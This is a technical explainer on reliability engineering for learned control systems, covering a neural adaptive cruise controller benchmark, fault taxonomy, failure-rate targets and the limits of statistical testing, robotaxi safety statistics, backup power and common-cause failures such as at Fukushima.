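# Reliability Engineering for Learned Control Systems: Backup Power, Failover, Watchdogs and Formal Verification

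## What each technique protects against, and what learning changes

Reliability engineering deals with how systems fail, how often, and how much harm follows. The operators of power plants, aircraft, railways and data centres cannot prevent every failure, so they try to ensure that most failures do little damage. They install batteries and generators, run two or three computers where one would do, fit timers that restart a stuck processor, and sometimes prove mathematically that a program meets its requirements. These methods were developed for controllers whose rules people wrote by hand. A learned controller, usually a neural network, gets its behaviour from training on data or from trial and error. The older methods still apply to it, but each rests on an assumption about how controllers fail, and learning weakens some of those assumptions.

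### The control loop

A control system steers a physical process, which engineers call the plant, toward a desired result. The plant might be a boiler, an aircraft or a car. MathWorks' *Components of a Feedback Control System* describes a feedback loop in which a sensor measures the plant's output, a controller compares the measurement with the desired value and computes a command, and an actuator applies the command to the plant. The cycle then repeats.

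Ordinary cruise control, which drivers could first buy as an option on the 1958 Chrysler Imperial, works this way. The car is the plant and the throttle is the actuator. The controller can be one line of arithmetic, and Caltech's *Cruise control* gives a common version:

throttle = a × (speed error) + b × (speed error added up over time)

The speed error is the desired speed minus the measured speed, and a and b are constants that the designer picks. In Caltech's simulation, the car reached the desired speed within about five seconds, even when its mass varied by a factor of three. This works because the feedback loop keeps measuring the actual speed and correcting the error. The loop also corrects for hills, wind and imprecise engine models, which lecture slides from the University of Illinois list among the things a designer cannot know in advance. Anyone who reads the rule can also tell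 that a car going too fast will get less fuel.

### A learned cruise controller

Adaptive cruise control also has to keep a safe distance from the car in front. A small learned version is a convenient example because it can be fully described in a few paragraphs. *Verification of Closed-loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2019) presents it as a test problem for verification software. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) includes it among the 12 problems in this year's ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition between such tools.

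The controller is a neural network with five layers of 20 neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant, and outputs the sum if it is positive or zero if it is not. The network has five inputs: the set speed, the desired time gap, the follower's speed, the distance to the lead car and the relative speed of the two cars. It outputs a single acceleration command every 0.1 s. The weights and constants total about 1,800 numbers.

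At the start of the test the follower is doing 30 to 30.2 m/s, or about 108 km/h. The lead car is 79 to 100 m ahead and slightly faster, at 32 to 32.2 m/s. It then brakes suddenly, with a commanded deceleration of 2 m/s². For the next 5 s, which is 50 commands from the network, the gap must satisfy

gap ≥ 10 m + 1.4 s × (follower's speed)

The required gap is 52 m at 30 m/s and 38 m at 20 m/s, so the follower gains room by slowing down. A follower that breaks the rule is too close, which is much less serious than a collision.

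All four tools in the 2026 competition proved that the network keeps the rule. The scenario is fairly mild. In five seconds the braking lead car still covers about 139 m, and a follower that held its speed would cover at most 151 m. Even from the shortest starting distance, that leaves a gap of about 67 m where 52 m is enough, so the network could break the rule only by speeding up behind a braking car. A reader could see from the signs in the one-line throttle rule that it would not do this, but showing the same for a network with 1,800 weights takes a proof.

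### Learned, not specified

For a conventional controller, engineers specify what it must do, programmers write code to match, and reviewers compare the two. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes verification, which establishes whether the team built the system correctly, from validation, which establishes whether it built the system that was needed. Verification needs a written requirement to check against.

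For a learned controller, the requirement exists mainly as training data and a score. The cruise network learned to imitate model predictive control, a method in which a computer repeatedly plans the best next few seconds of driving using a mathematical model of the car. Training starts from examples of situations paired with good commands, and an optimisation program adjusts the network's weights until a score for the mismatch between its commands and the good ones is small. Nobody writes a rule such as "brake when the lead car brakes". After training, the weights stay fixed and determine the controller's response to every possible input, including those nobody thought about.

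A score is a poor substitute for a specification, partly because it is usually an average, so a large mistake on one example in 100,000 hardly changes it, and partly because it depends on which situations the data contain. The gap rule is a proper written requirement, but the benchmark's designers wrote it to check the network, and it covers only one manoeuvre. It doesn't specify what should happen when another car cuts in or when the radar picks up an echo from a bridge.

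An experiment with a cruise network of the same size shows how much can depend on the training conditions. In *NNV*, Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained the network on a simplified, linear model of the car, then checked it in a harsher scenario than the current benchmark. The gap started at 59 to 62 m, only 6 to 10 m more than required, and the lead car braked with a command of 5 m/s². On the linear model, the network kept the required gap when the lead car started at 27 to 30 m/s, but not when it started at 24 to 27 m/s. When Tran and colleagues added a small friction term to the model, the network failed in every speed band, which they called surprising.

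At 30 m/s the friction term slows a car by roughly 0.05 m/s², about one per cent of the lead car's braking command. If friction alone accounts for the change, the network's margin on the linear model must have been very small. But the second model also ran in continuous time, while the first moved in steps of 0.1 s, so friction may not be the only cause. The 2026 benchmark contains a drag term of the same size and its network passes, though with a much larger starting gap, so the result does not show that friction makes learned cruise control fail in general. It shows only that a good result on the training model did not indicate how close the controller was to failing on a slightly different one.

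Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues make this argument more generally in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026). They argue that data-driven behaviour undermines the assumption that a system has an explicit specification and that someone can check its correctness independently, and that a strong benchmark result for one model does not establish that the whole system behaves correctly. They have much larger models in mind, whose outputs may vary from run to run, whereas the cruise network always returns the same command for the same five inputs. That repeatability is useful to a tester, but it gives no information about untested inputs.

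### Faults, errors and failures

Most of the field takes its vocabulary from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which distinguishes failures, errors and faults. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the actual or presumed cause of the error.

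Suppose water corrodes a radar connector. The corroded connector is the fault, and it may lie dormant for months. It then causes the computer to store a distance of 90 m when the true distance is 50 m, and that wrong number is the error. If the controller uses the number and the car does not brake, the car has failed, but if a correct reading overwrites the number first, the error causes no failure.

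The same paper defines reliability as continuity of correct service, availability as readiness for correct service, and safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. These qualities can conflict. Suppose a car pulls off the road and parks whenever two of its sensors disagree, which happens twice a day. The car is unreliable because its journeys are interrupted, and it is unavailable while parked. It may still be very safe, because a car parked off the road is in a safe state, a condition that the system can reach and hold without causing harm. Making the car less sensitive to disagreement increases availability but may reduce safety. Avižienis and colleagues identify this conflict between availability and safety as one that forces designers to make trade-offs. An aircraft in mid-flight has no safe state close at hand, so its safety depends largely on continuous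 control.

Failures also differ in how they look from outside. In a timing failure the output comes too early or too late, and in a content failure the output itself is wrong. Either kind can occur with or without a warning signal. A program that crashes usually stops producing output, which other equipment can detect. A neural network with a misleading input still does its usual arithmetic and delivers a number on time and in the right format. An acceleration command of 0.5 m/s² may be correct on an open road and dangerous behind a braking car, and the two cases can't be distinguished from the number alone. Unsignalled content failures like this are the characteristic problem of learned controllers.

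### Random hardware faults and design faults

A random hardware fault is a physical breakdown, such as a failed chip or power supply, that affects one unit at an unpredictable time. The international safety standard IEC 61508 attributes the resulting failures to hardware degradation. In *Systematic and random error in systems*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Morgan (2018) objects that this wording is incomplete and gives the example of stray photons that change a bit in memory. Nothing has worn out in that case, but engineers would treat it the same way for most purposes, because it affects one unit at one moment while an identical unit beside it keeps working.

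A design fault is an error in every copy of a program, model or specification, and it causes a failure whenever the triggering input arrives. The standards call the resulting failures "systematic". The entry *systematic failure* (2014) in Electropedia, an online dictionary of technical terms, describes a failure that follows deterministically from a certain cause and that only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or documentation can eliminate, so replacing the broken unit with an identical one does not help. In the ILO Encyclopaedia, Ron Bell counts mistakes in the specification as well as the design among these faults. By this definition, any wrong command that the cruise network computes from correct inputs on healthy hardware results from a design fault, even though no engineer made an identifiable slip. Fixing the fault requires changing the design, in this case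 by retraining the network or restricting its use.

Whether spare units help depends on whether the fault is physical or in the design. Avižienis and colleagues point out that identical channels can protect against physical faults, assuming hardware components fail independently. They cannot tolerate a design fault that recurs with the same input, because every channel will fail together. This is one form of common-cause failure, which the IEC defines as the failure of several items, otherwise considered independent, from a single cause. Another is a flood that reaches both of a building's generators. An IAEA report on digital controls in nuclear plants describes how one event can trigger the same systematic fault in several systems at once, and notes that engineers still debate how to demonstrate that this cannot happen. Two copies of the cruise network would share all their learned errors,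 and separately trained networks may share some too.

Whether the triggering input ever arrives depends on where people use the system. Its operating domain is the set of stated conditions (places, weather, speeds, traffic) in which its designers intend it to work. For a conventional controller, the domain and the specification come from the same sort of document, so a reviewer can compare them directly. A learned controller also has a boundary around the situations its training data covered, which may not match the operating domain. For example, the domain might be "motorways, dry or wet, up to 120 km/h", while the data contains very few wet motorways at night. A car there would meet an out-of-distribution input, one unlike those the model was trained on, without leaving its approved conditions. Violations can also occur in ordinary conditions within the domain. Tran and colleagues found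 them at lead-car speeds of 24 to 27 m/s, which are normal on a motorway.

### Five techniques and their assumptions

Backup power keeps equipment running when the main supply fails. Redundancy provides more than one unit for the same job, and failover transfers control from a failed unit to a standby. A watchdog timer is a countdown circuit that resets or isolates a computer unless the computer signals in time. A runtime monitor checks the controller's inputs, outputs or predicted effects during operation, and can hand over to a simpler fallback controller that performs less well but keeps the system safe. Formal verification proves mathematically that a model of the system satisfies a stated property for every input or state the proof covers.

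| Technique | Failure answered | Assumption relied on | How a learned controller strains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup power | Loss of the main electricity supply | The backup feeds everything the controller needs | A large model may need more power, or remote services |
| Redundancy and failover | Random hardware fault in one unit | Units fail independently | Copies of one network share every learned error |
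| Watchdog timer | A computer that hangs or runs late | A faulty computer misses its signal | A network can give a wrong output on time |
| Runtime monitor with fallback | An unsafe command from the main controller | The monitor has true readings and enough time | The readings may come from learned perception |
| Formal verification | Design faults that violate a stated property | The property and the model match reality | Much of the requirement was never written down |

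The backup-power row hardly matters for the cruise network, whose 1,800 numbers fit on almost any chip. It starts to matter when a controller needs a rack of processors or a connection to a distant data centre. Redundancy and watchdogs still work as well as ever against the failures they were invented for, because the chip running a neural network breaks down like any other chip. But relying on them for more is dangerous, because a car with two computers, two batteries and a watchdog on each processor has no protection against a bad weight.

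That leaves the monitor and the proof to deal with design faults. A proof covers the controller itself, so it gets harder as the network grows, and retraining requires a new proof. The monitor and its fallback work regardless of how the main controller computes its commands. Hobbs and colleagues consider this a major advantage because engineers can verify the safety mechanism once and then change the main controller without repeating the work. They also warn that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller, and that guarantees derived from a model no longer hold when the real system differs significantly from it. The second warning applies equally to proofs. In the experiment by Tran and colleagues, the proof that the network was safe at 27 to 30 m/s was correct for the linear car but did not apply to the car with friction.

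## Setting a failure target and finding how much testing can prove

No controller is perfectly reliable, so before engineers can choose among spare computers, monitors and proofs, they have to decide how often each kind of failure may happen. The limit depends on how much harm the failure does. A cruise controller might be allowed to brake slightly late once a month, which is a nuisance, but not to accelerate into a stopped lorry that often.

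### From severity to a number

For large aircraft, the US aviation regulator ties the permitted frequency of a failure to the harm it does. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives each class of failure a ceiling, expressed as the average probability per flight hour:

| Class | Typical harm | Ceiling per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | 10⁻³ (one in a thousand) |
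| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) |

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains how the last figure is derived. The overall objective is less than one accident per 10 million hours. Designers assume, without counting, that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, so each condition is allowed a hundredth of the total. The FAA has kept these figures since the Concorde programme because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service.

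Approval requires more than a calculated 10⁻⁹. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Numerical targets apply only to hazards the FAA calls "statistically controllable", which in practice means mainly random hardware faults. For design faults in complex systems, where exhaustive testing is impossible or impractical, the FAA accepts development assurance, which is planned work to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and implementation, with more rigour where the harm would be greater.

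IEC 61508 starts from the risk without any protection. Suppose a boiler would burst once in 10 years if nothing shut it down, and its owner can tolerate a burst once in 5,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail on at most one demand in 500. The standard groups such requirements into four safety integrity levels. For a system that acts only occasionally, level 1 allows one failure in every 10 to 100 demands and each further level is ten times stricter, which puts the boiler at level 2. For a system that works continuously, like a cruise controller, level 1 allows 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour and level 4 allows 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸. These rates, too, are for random hardware faults. The standard addresses design faults by prescribing development methods, which become more demanding at each level.

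### Listing hazards and dividing the target

Failure mode and effects analysis works upward from the parts. The analyst lists each part, each way it can fail, and the effects of each failure. The cruise controller's radar might give no reading, give a frozen reading or overestimate the distance. A missing reading is easy to detect, while an overestimate makes the car follow too closely. The FAA notes that nobody can do this exhaustively for the components inside modern microcircuits, so analysts often list failures of functions instead and make up for the lost detail with cautious assumptions. The neural network also has to be analyzed by function. "Commands too much acceleration" is a valid entry, but the analyst can't trace it to a broken part, because all 1,800 numbers may still have the values set in training.

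A fault tree works downward from one bad outcome. Suppose the outcome is that the car fails to slow behind a braking vehicle, and the designers allow this 10⁻⁷ times per hour, the upper edge of level 3. The tree below has four branches, any of which can cause the outcome on its own. Two of the branches require two events to occur together. The rates are invented for illustration.

| Branch | Calculation | Rate per hour |
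|---|---|---|
| Radar reads too long, and the camera check misses it | 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Computer hangs, and the watchdog is already broken | 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Brakes do not respond to the command | single event | 10⁻⁸ |
| Network computes a wrong command from correct inputs | single event | whatever is left: 7 × 10⁻⁸ |

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the paired events are independent. Fog that confuses both radar and camera would raise the probability of the first branch far above the product. The watchdog's failure probability of 10⁻³ also depends on maintenance. If watchdogs break at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour and a workshop checks them every 1,000 hours, the chance that one is already broken when needed can reach 10⁻³.

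In aviation, hidden failures like this can face a separate probability limit. In a worked example, the FAA combines an event that has a probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per flight with a hidden failure that has a 4 × 10⁻³ chance of being present. The product is 10⁻⁹, but the design does not comply because the hidden failure's probability exceeds the FAA's limit of 1 in 1,000.

Both methods look for failures, whereas system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, looks for control actions that would be unsafe in context, whether or not anything has failed. The analyst draws the control loops, including those that run through people. For each command, they ask whether harm could follow if it is missing, comes when it shouldn't, comes too early or too late, or stops too soon or lasts too long. They then work out why a controller might act in any of these ways. For example,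 a driver might set cruise control to 120 km/h, spend ten minutes behind a lorry at 80, and then take an exit. With the lorry gone, the radar correctly reports a clear road, and the cruise controller correctly accelerates towards 120 on the exit's tight bend.

A power cut in San Francisco caused a similar problem on a larger scale. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the robotaxi company's account of the day, describes cars that treated dark traffic lights as four-way stops, as designed, and crossed more than 7,000 of them. The cars also occasionally requested confirmation before proceeding. So many requests arrived at once that some answers came late, which added to the congestion. This could happen without any part of a car breaking. An analyst using STPA would list the late confirmation as an unsafe control action and turn it into a requirement, such as a limit on how long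 a car may wait in a junction. STPA does not produce a probability, so it can't fill in the last row of the table.

### The rule of three

No component catalogue lists the network's figure of 7 × 10⁻⁸. Development assurance does not supply it either, and relies on written requirements, which a learned controller mostly lacks. The obvious alternative is to run the controller for a long time and count its failures.

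Suppose failures occur independently at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in n hours is

e^(−λn)

Now suppose a test of n hours really does end without a failure. A high λ would make that result unlikely. The value of λ that gives it a probability of exactly 5 per cent satisfies

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three: no failures in n hours bounds the rate at about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. If the true rate were higher than that, at least 95 per cent of such tests would have shown a failure. (It does not follow that the rate has a 95 per cent chance of being lower. That would need an opinion about the rate before the test.)

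The rule requires 43 million failure-free hours, or about 4,900 years, for the network's share of the fault tree. A target of one failure in a billion hours requires 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years. Running 10,000 aircraft in parallel would reduce that to about 34 years. A single failure during testing raises the rule's 3 to about 4.7, which increases the required testing by more than half.

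### Counting miles

The death rate on US roads is high enough that the same calculation gives a test distance a driverless fleet could feasibly cover. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026) estimates 16,750 deaths on US roads in the first half of 2026, or 1.02 per 100 million vehicle miles. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would need to drive 294 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, about 92 per cent of that distance.

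The comparison is less favourable than it looks, because the mileage would count as a failure-free run only if nobody had died in a crash involving one of the cars. Waymo does not publish deaths separately, because it has too few miles for a statistically meaningful result. With one death, the requirement would be about 465 million miles. The roads also differ, since the national rate covers everything from rural highways to city centres, while Waymo's published comparison covers surface streets in a few cities.

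A good fleet could also easily fail this test. A fleet twice as safe as the average driver would have 1.5 deaths on average over 294 million miles, so it would have only a 22 per cent chance of having none. Over about 1.2 billion miles it would have about six deaths on average, and six would be just few enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that it was safer than the average driver.

Measuring more frequent events takes far less driving. Waymo's figures imply about 180 crashes with any reported injury, while human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had over 1,000. That difference is much too large to be chance. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for humans, using only about 50 million miles of driving. Road mileage can therefore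 show whether a fleet has fewer ordinary crashes and is only beginning to provide evidence about deaths, but both are far more frequent than one in a billion per hour.

### Butler and Finelli's argument

Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991) that no way of using test data gets around this. They wrote about conventional software, where inputs vary and the ones that trigger design faults turn up at unpredictable times. Failures therefore look random from outside, and the arithmetic above applies. For a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per ten-hour flight, they calculated that 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years on average to produce the first failure.

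Fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement would also take too long. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six versions. From that trend, they estimated that programmers would have to remove about 17 faults to reach 10⁻⁹ per hour, and that finding the last fault alone would take about 22 billion test inputs. This would take 42 years for a program that handled one input a minute in service, even if tests ran 1,000 times faster than that. At 10,000 to 100,000 inputs per hour, a range that includes the cruise network's 36,000 (ten commands a second), it would take tens or hundreds of thousands of years.

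Redundancy looks like a better escape. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, a voter takes the majority, and each version fails on one input in a million (p = 10⁻⁶). If the versions fail independently, the chance that at least two fail together is about

3p² = 3 × 10⁻¹²

At one input per second, that comes to about 10⁻⁸ per hour, and modest testing is enough to establish each version's p. But this result holds only if the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli showed that if they don't, the system's failure probability over that hour could be anything from zero to about one in 100.

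Independence cannot be assumed, because people can make the same mistake on the same hard case, as they did in Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 versions of one program. Testing for independence raises the original problem again. For the system to fail less than once in a billion hours, any two versions must fail together less often than that, and the only direct way to check is to wait for joint failures. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that each fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. If those failures were independent, two versions would fail together at a rate of about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If the true joint rate were 10⁻⁷, a thousand times higher, a 100-year test would most likely still produce no joint failures.

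A program may well be reliable enough, but testing can't establish that at this level, so confidence has to come from another source. Butler and Finelli disliked both of the options they saw, which were to lower the requirement or to give up on measuring whether software meets it.

### Attempts to need less testing

One reply is that nobody starts from complete ignorance. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, argue that there must be grounds for confidence in a driverless car before it has a long record of safe driving. To match the average German driver, the car must have an accident rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour. Showing this by the rule of three requires 300,000 hours without an accident. A large fleet can accumulate those hours, but the developer needs the evidence before there is a large fleet.

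Conservative Bayesian inference makes use of earlier confidence without exaggerating it. The assessor commits to one modest statement, for example 90 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below some very good value ε. The method then assumes the worst arrangement of beliefs that fits the statement: the 90 per cent sits exactly at ε, and the other 10 per cent sits just above the target λ, where the controller is unacceptable but hardest to catch. After t hours without failure, the confidence that the target is met is at least

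0.9e^(−εt) / (0.9e^(−εt) + 0.1e^(−λt))

For the cruise network, with λ = 7 × 10⁻⁸ and an ε ten times smaller, raising the confidence from 90 to 95 per cent takes about 12 million hours, compared with 43 million under the rule of three. An assessor who starts only 50 per cent sure needs 47 million. The saving therefore depends on the assessor's initial confidence, which the assessor must be able to defend. A mathematical proof or a long record with very similar systems might be enough to support it, but a high benchmark score is not.

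Simulation can accumulate test hours faster. A thousand computers, each running 100 times faster than real time, would cover 3 billion hours in about three and a half years. But the result would bound the failure rate only in the simulated world. In the experiment by Tran and colleagues, switching to a slightly different model of the same car turned passes into failures.

Simulation is more convincing when it recreates specific events that are known to have happened. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and substituted its own software for one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about crashes that people cause, but the reconstructions can't include crashes that only a driverless car would cause.

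Rare-event sampling concentrates tests on conditions where failures are likely. Suppose a dangerous failure can happen only when the lead car brakes hard, which it does in one minute of driving out of 10,000. To show a failure rate below 10⁻⁸ per minute, ordinary testing needs 300 million failure-free minutes. Testing only hard braking needs 30,000. Those minutes show that the failure rate during hard braking is below 10⁻⁴ per minute, and hard braking makes up 10⁻⁴ of driving, so the overall rate is below 10⁻⁸. More general versions oversample difficult conditions and weight each failure by its probability in real use divided by its probability in the test. The method depends on knowing how common the difficult conditions are and on having found all of them. If the network also fails when the radar picks up an echo from a bridge, testing only hard braking won't reveal that failure.

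Popov and colleagues take a related approach by splitting an accident into steps that occur often enough to measure. In their model, a hazard appears, the car's perception detects it, detects it late or overlooks it, and some undetected hazards end in a crash. They estimate how often hazards arise from recordings of human driving, separately for fast and slow driving and for junctions and open road. They then calculate the accident rate. A weakness is that the model includes only hazards that call for braking.

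Near misses offer another short cut because they far outnumber crashes, but it is difficult to convert a near-miss rate into a crash rate. Estimating serious crashes from injury crashes presents a similar difficulty. In the human figures that Waymo uses for comparison, about 6 per cent of injury crashes are serious or fatal. Applied to Waymo's roughly 180 injury crashes, that proportion predicts about ten serious ones, but the published reduction implies only three. The reduction also varies by type of crash. Injury crashes at intersections are 96 per cent below the human figure, while rear-end injury crashes are only 48 per cent below. The human ratio overestimated Waymo's serious crashes by a factor of about three, but it could underestimate them for another system. Near misses are much more useful for finding a specific problem than for proving that a rate is low.

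### New conditions and retrained models

These calculations all assume that the tests resemble actual use. Suppose a cruise controller runs for 3 million hours without a failure, and one hour in 1,000 is on a wet motorway at night. The overall bound is one failure per million hours, but only 3,000 of those hours were wet and dark, so the bound for that condition is one per 1,000 hours. If the car is then sold in a rainier country, where one hour in 20 is wet and dark, the evidence is consistent with one failure every 20,000 hours, 50 times the original bound. A conventional controller has the same statistical problem, but a reviewer can read its rule and check whether rain or darkness matters.

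In one such case, California regulators barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026 after three of them entered an active construction closure on a highway near Burlingame (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo had already made corrections after similar incidents in May. Nobody was hurt and nothing collided, so the incidents don't change the injury statistics. Those statistics also compare driving on surface streets, where a low crash rate is little evidence of how the cars will handle closed freeway lanes.

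In principle, a retrained network is a new controller with no test hours. After a conventional software change, an engineer can often trace which functions it affects and keep the evidence for the rest. But retraining can alter all 1,800 numbers in the cruise network at once, and may improve its behavior in one situation while introducing an error in another. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that constant changes to Waymo's software and vehicles make it hard to draw definitive conclusions from its mileage.

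Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases, since dividing them would leave too few for each. The pooled record is a reasonable way to judge the service so far, but it doesn't establish that the next release is safe. Waymo assesses that separately, putting each new release through its own approval process and using the crash statistics as a check afterwards. Conservative Bayesian inference allows old miles to support some confidence in a new version if the developer can give reasons to expect it to be no worse. Releasing it to a few cars first limits the harm if those reasons are wrong, but the evidence then builds up slowly. Even a whole fleet driving 5 million miles a week would need more than a year on unchanged software to reach 294 million miles.

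## Backup power and planning for the loss of outside services

Most testing happens on ordinary days, when the electricity and mobile network are working. It provides little evidence about the few hours in a year when one of them fails and many of the things a controller depends on can stop together. Engineers therefore plan separately for the loss of each outside service, starting with electricity.

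### The power chain

The chain is easiest to follow in a fixed installation, such as a control room that needs 10 kW. A rack of processors running a large learned controller uses 8 kW of that, and the sensors, radios and a simple fallback controller use the other 2 kW.

The site normally draws power from dual feeds, two lines that preferably come from different substations along different routes, because one digger can cut both cables if they share a trench. Even with separate routes and substations, a regional blackout cuts power to both lines.

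An automatic transfer switch monitors the incoming voltage. When the voltage drops, the switch signals the generator to start, disconnects the building from the grid and connects it to the generator. It has to disconnect the grid first, because the generator would otherwise feed power into the dead lines and could kill a repair worker. When the grid recovers, the switch waits several minutes before switching back, in case the supply drops again. All the building's power passes through this one device, so if it jams, the equipment can lose power even when both the grid and the generator are working.

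Most computers can tolerate a power interruption of only about a fiftieth of a second, but a diesel generator typically takes 10 to 30 seconds to start and take over the load. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) runs the computers from a battery until then. In the most common design for critical equipment, the UPS converts the incoming alternating current to direct current, which keeps the battery charged, and then converts it back for the computers. Because the battery is always connected, power to the computers is not interrupted when the outside supply fails.

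The battery's size follows from the load and the time it has to cover:

energy = 10 kW × 30 s = 0.083 kWh

That is about as much as a large laptop battery holds, but it is enough only if the generator starts at the first attempt. If it doesn't, a technician may need ten minutes to reach it and start it by hand, or the operators may need that long to shut the plant down in an orderly way. Ten minutes at 10 kW takes 1.67 kWh. The UPS loses about a tenth in conversion, so the battery must supply 1.85 kWh. Near the end of its life it holds perhaps 80 per cent of its original charge, which raises the requirement to 2.3 kWh. A lead-acid battery also delivers only about half its rated energy when discharged in ten minutes, so the site should buy about 4.6 kWh, some 55 times the first estimate.

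Even that battery may be of little use unless it also powers the cooling. In a 50 m³ room, computers drawing 10 kW heat the air by about 1 °C every six seconds if the walls and equipment absorb none of the heat.

A diesel generator burns about 0.3 litres per kilowatt-hour. The site might need 20 kW including cooling, so running it for two days would take about 290 litres. Stored diesel deteriorates as water and microbes get into it, and the residue can block a filter in the first hour of real use. Fuel delivery contracts are least reliable in a regional blackout, when hospitals and data centres across the area call the same suppliers.

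If the supply still falls short, operators disconnect equipment in a preset order, a practice called load shedding. Office lighting and any training runs go first. The learned controller can go next, which cuts the load from 10 kW to 2 kW and makes the battery last at least five times as long. The sensors, radios and fallback controller go last. Switching off a conventional controller rarely helps, because it uses so little power. Operators must shed the learned controller while the fallback can still keep the plant out of danger.

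A car needs much less. If a driverless car's computers, sensors, steering and brakes together draw 2 kW, they use 67 Wh during a two-minute drive to the side of the road. A laptop battery holds that much energy, although it couldn't deliver it fast enough. A car can therefore easily carry enough backup power to get off the road. In the two large robotaxi stoppages described below, the cars had electricity throughout.

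### Two generators and one flood

If a generator fails to start on one attempt in 100, a site with two independent generators loses both on

0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 10,000 attempts

If one failure in 20 comes from a cause that stops both generators, such as bad fuel in a shared tank, shared causes alone stop both on 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 of attempts. Separate failures add 0.0095 × 0.0095 ≈ 0.0001. The total is about 0.0006, or 1 in 1,700, which is six times the 0.0001 expected if all failures were independent. Adding a third generator on the same tank hardly helps, because the shared causes would still stop all three on 0.0005 of attempts.

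Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear power plant on Japan's Pacific coast, had six reactors and 13 emergency diesel generators. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off all its outside power, and the available generators started as intended. About 50 minutes later a tsunami about 14 to 15 m high reached the site. The operator had prepared for a tsunami of about 6 m, and four of the reactors stood on ground only 10 m above the sea.

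The water flooded generators in the basements and destroyed the pumps on the shore that supplied them with cooling water. Two air-cooled generators in another building stayed dry but were useless, because the flood had reached the switchgear that connected them to the reactors. The flood also disabled the batteries of reactors 1 and 2. Reactor 3's batteries still worked, and operators made them last more than a day by disconnecting less important equipment, but power did not return in time. All three reactors that had been running melted down.

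One generator beside reactor 6 kept working, and the staff used it to supply reactors 5 and 6, which survived. Unlike the others, it was air-cooled and stood on ground 3 m higher, and its switchgear had stayed dry. If twelve generators each had an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, all twelve would fail together once in 10²⁴ occasions. That calculation is useless for this site because one wave could reach nearly all the generators, so their failures were not independent.

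Engineers look for such weaknesses by tracing everything each generator needs, including its fuel tank, pumps, cooling, control panel, switchgear and cables, and marking each item's room and height on a drawing. They then check whether a fire or flood in any one room would disable both generators. Such an event is a shared cause of failure, even if the generators themselves stand at opposite ends of the site. The remedy is to separate the two sets of equipment by walls, distance or height.

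Running a generator for ten minutes without a load shows that it starts. Running it for several hours at full load also shows whether its fuel pump and cooling can keep up. The most informative test is to open the main breaker, because the transfer switch, battery, generator and cooling then all have to work in sequence. Many operators avoid this test because a failure would interrupt real work, but a fault during a planned test with technicians present does much less harm than the same fault in a blackout.

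Monthly start tests can't establish how often both generators would fail. By the rule of three, showing that one generator fails on fewer than 1 start in 100 takes 300 successful starts, or 25 years of tests. Showing that a shared cause stops both on fewer than 1 attempt in 2,000 would take 6,000 joint starts, or 500 years. A system drawing that shows what the generators share is better evidence about shared causes than the test record.

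### Network, cloud, maps and remote staff

The neural cruise controller needs electricity, a radar and a speed reading. Many larger systems also depend on services that other people run, often far away. An engineer can list these services in the same way as the rooms in a power station and test the loss of each:

| Service | What the controller loses | How to test the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile network | Contact with staff and servers | Cut the link at speed, in a tunnel and in the middle of a junction |
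| Cloud service | Routes, permissions, or a large model that runs in a data centre | Block the servers while the network stays up |
| Maps | Lane layouts, closures and speed limits | Load an old map and close a lane that it shows as open |
| Satellite positioning | Position and accurate time | Remove the signal, then supply one that is 50 m off |
| Remote staff | Confirmation in unclear situations | Withhold answers for half an hour, for one car and then for a simulated fleet |
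| Traffic signals | The usual rules of priority | Drive a route on which every signal is dark |

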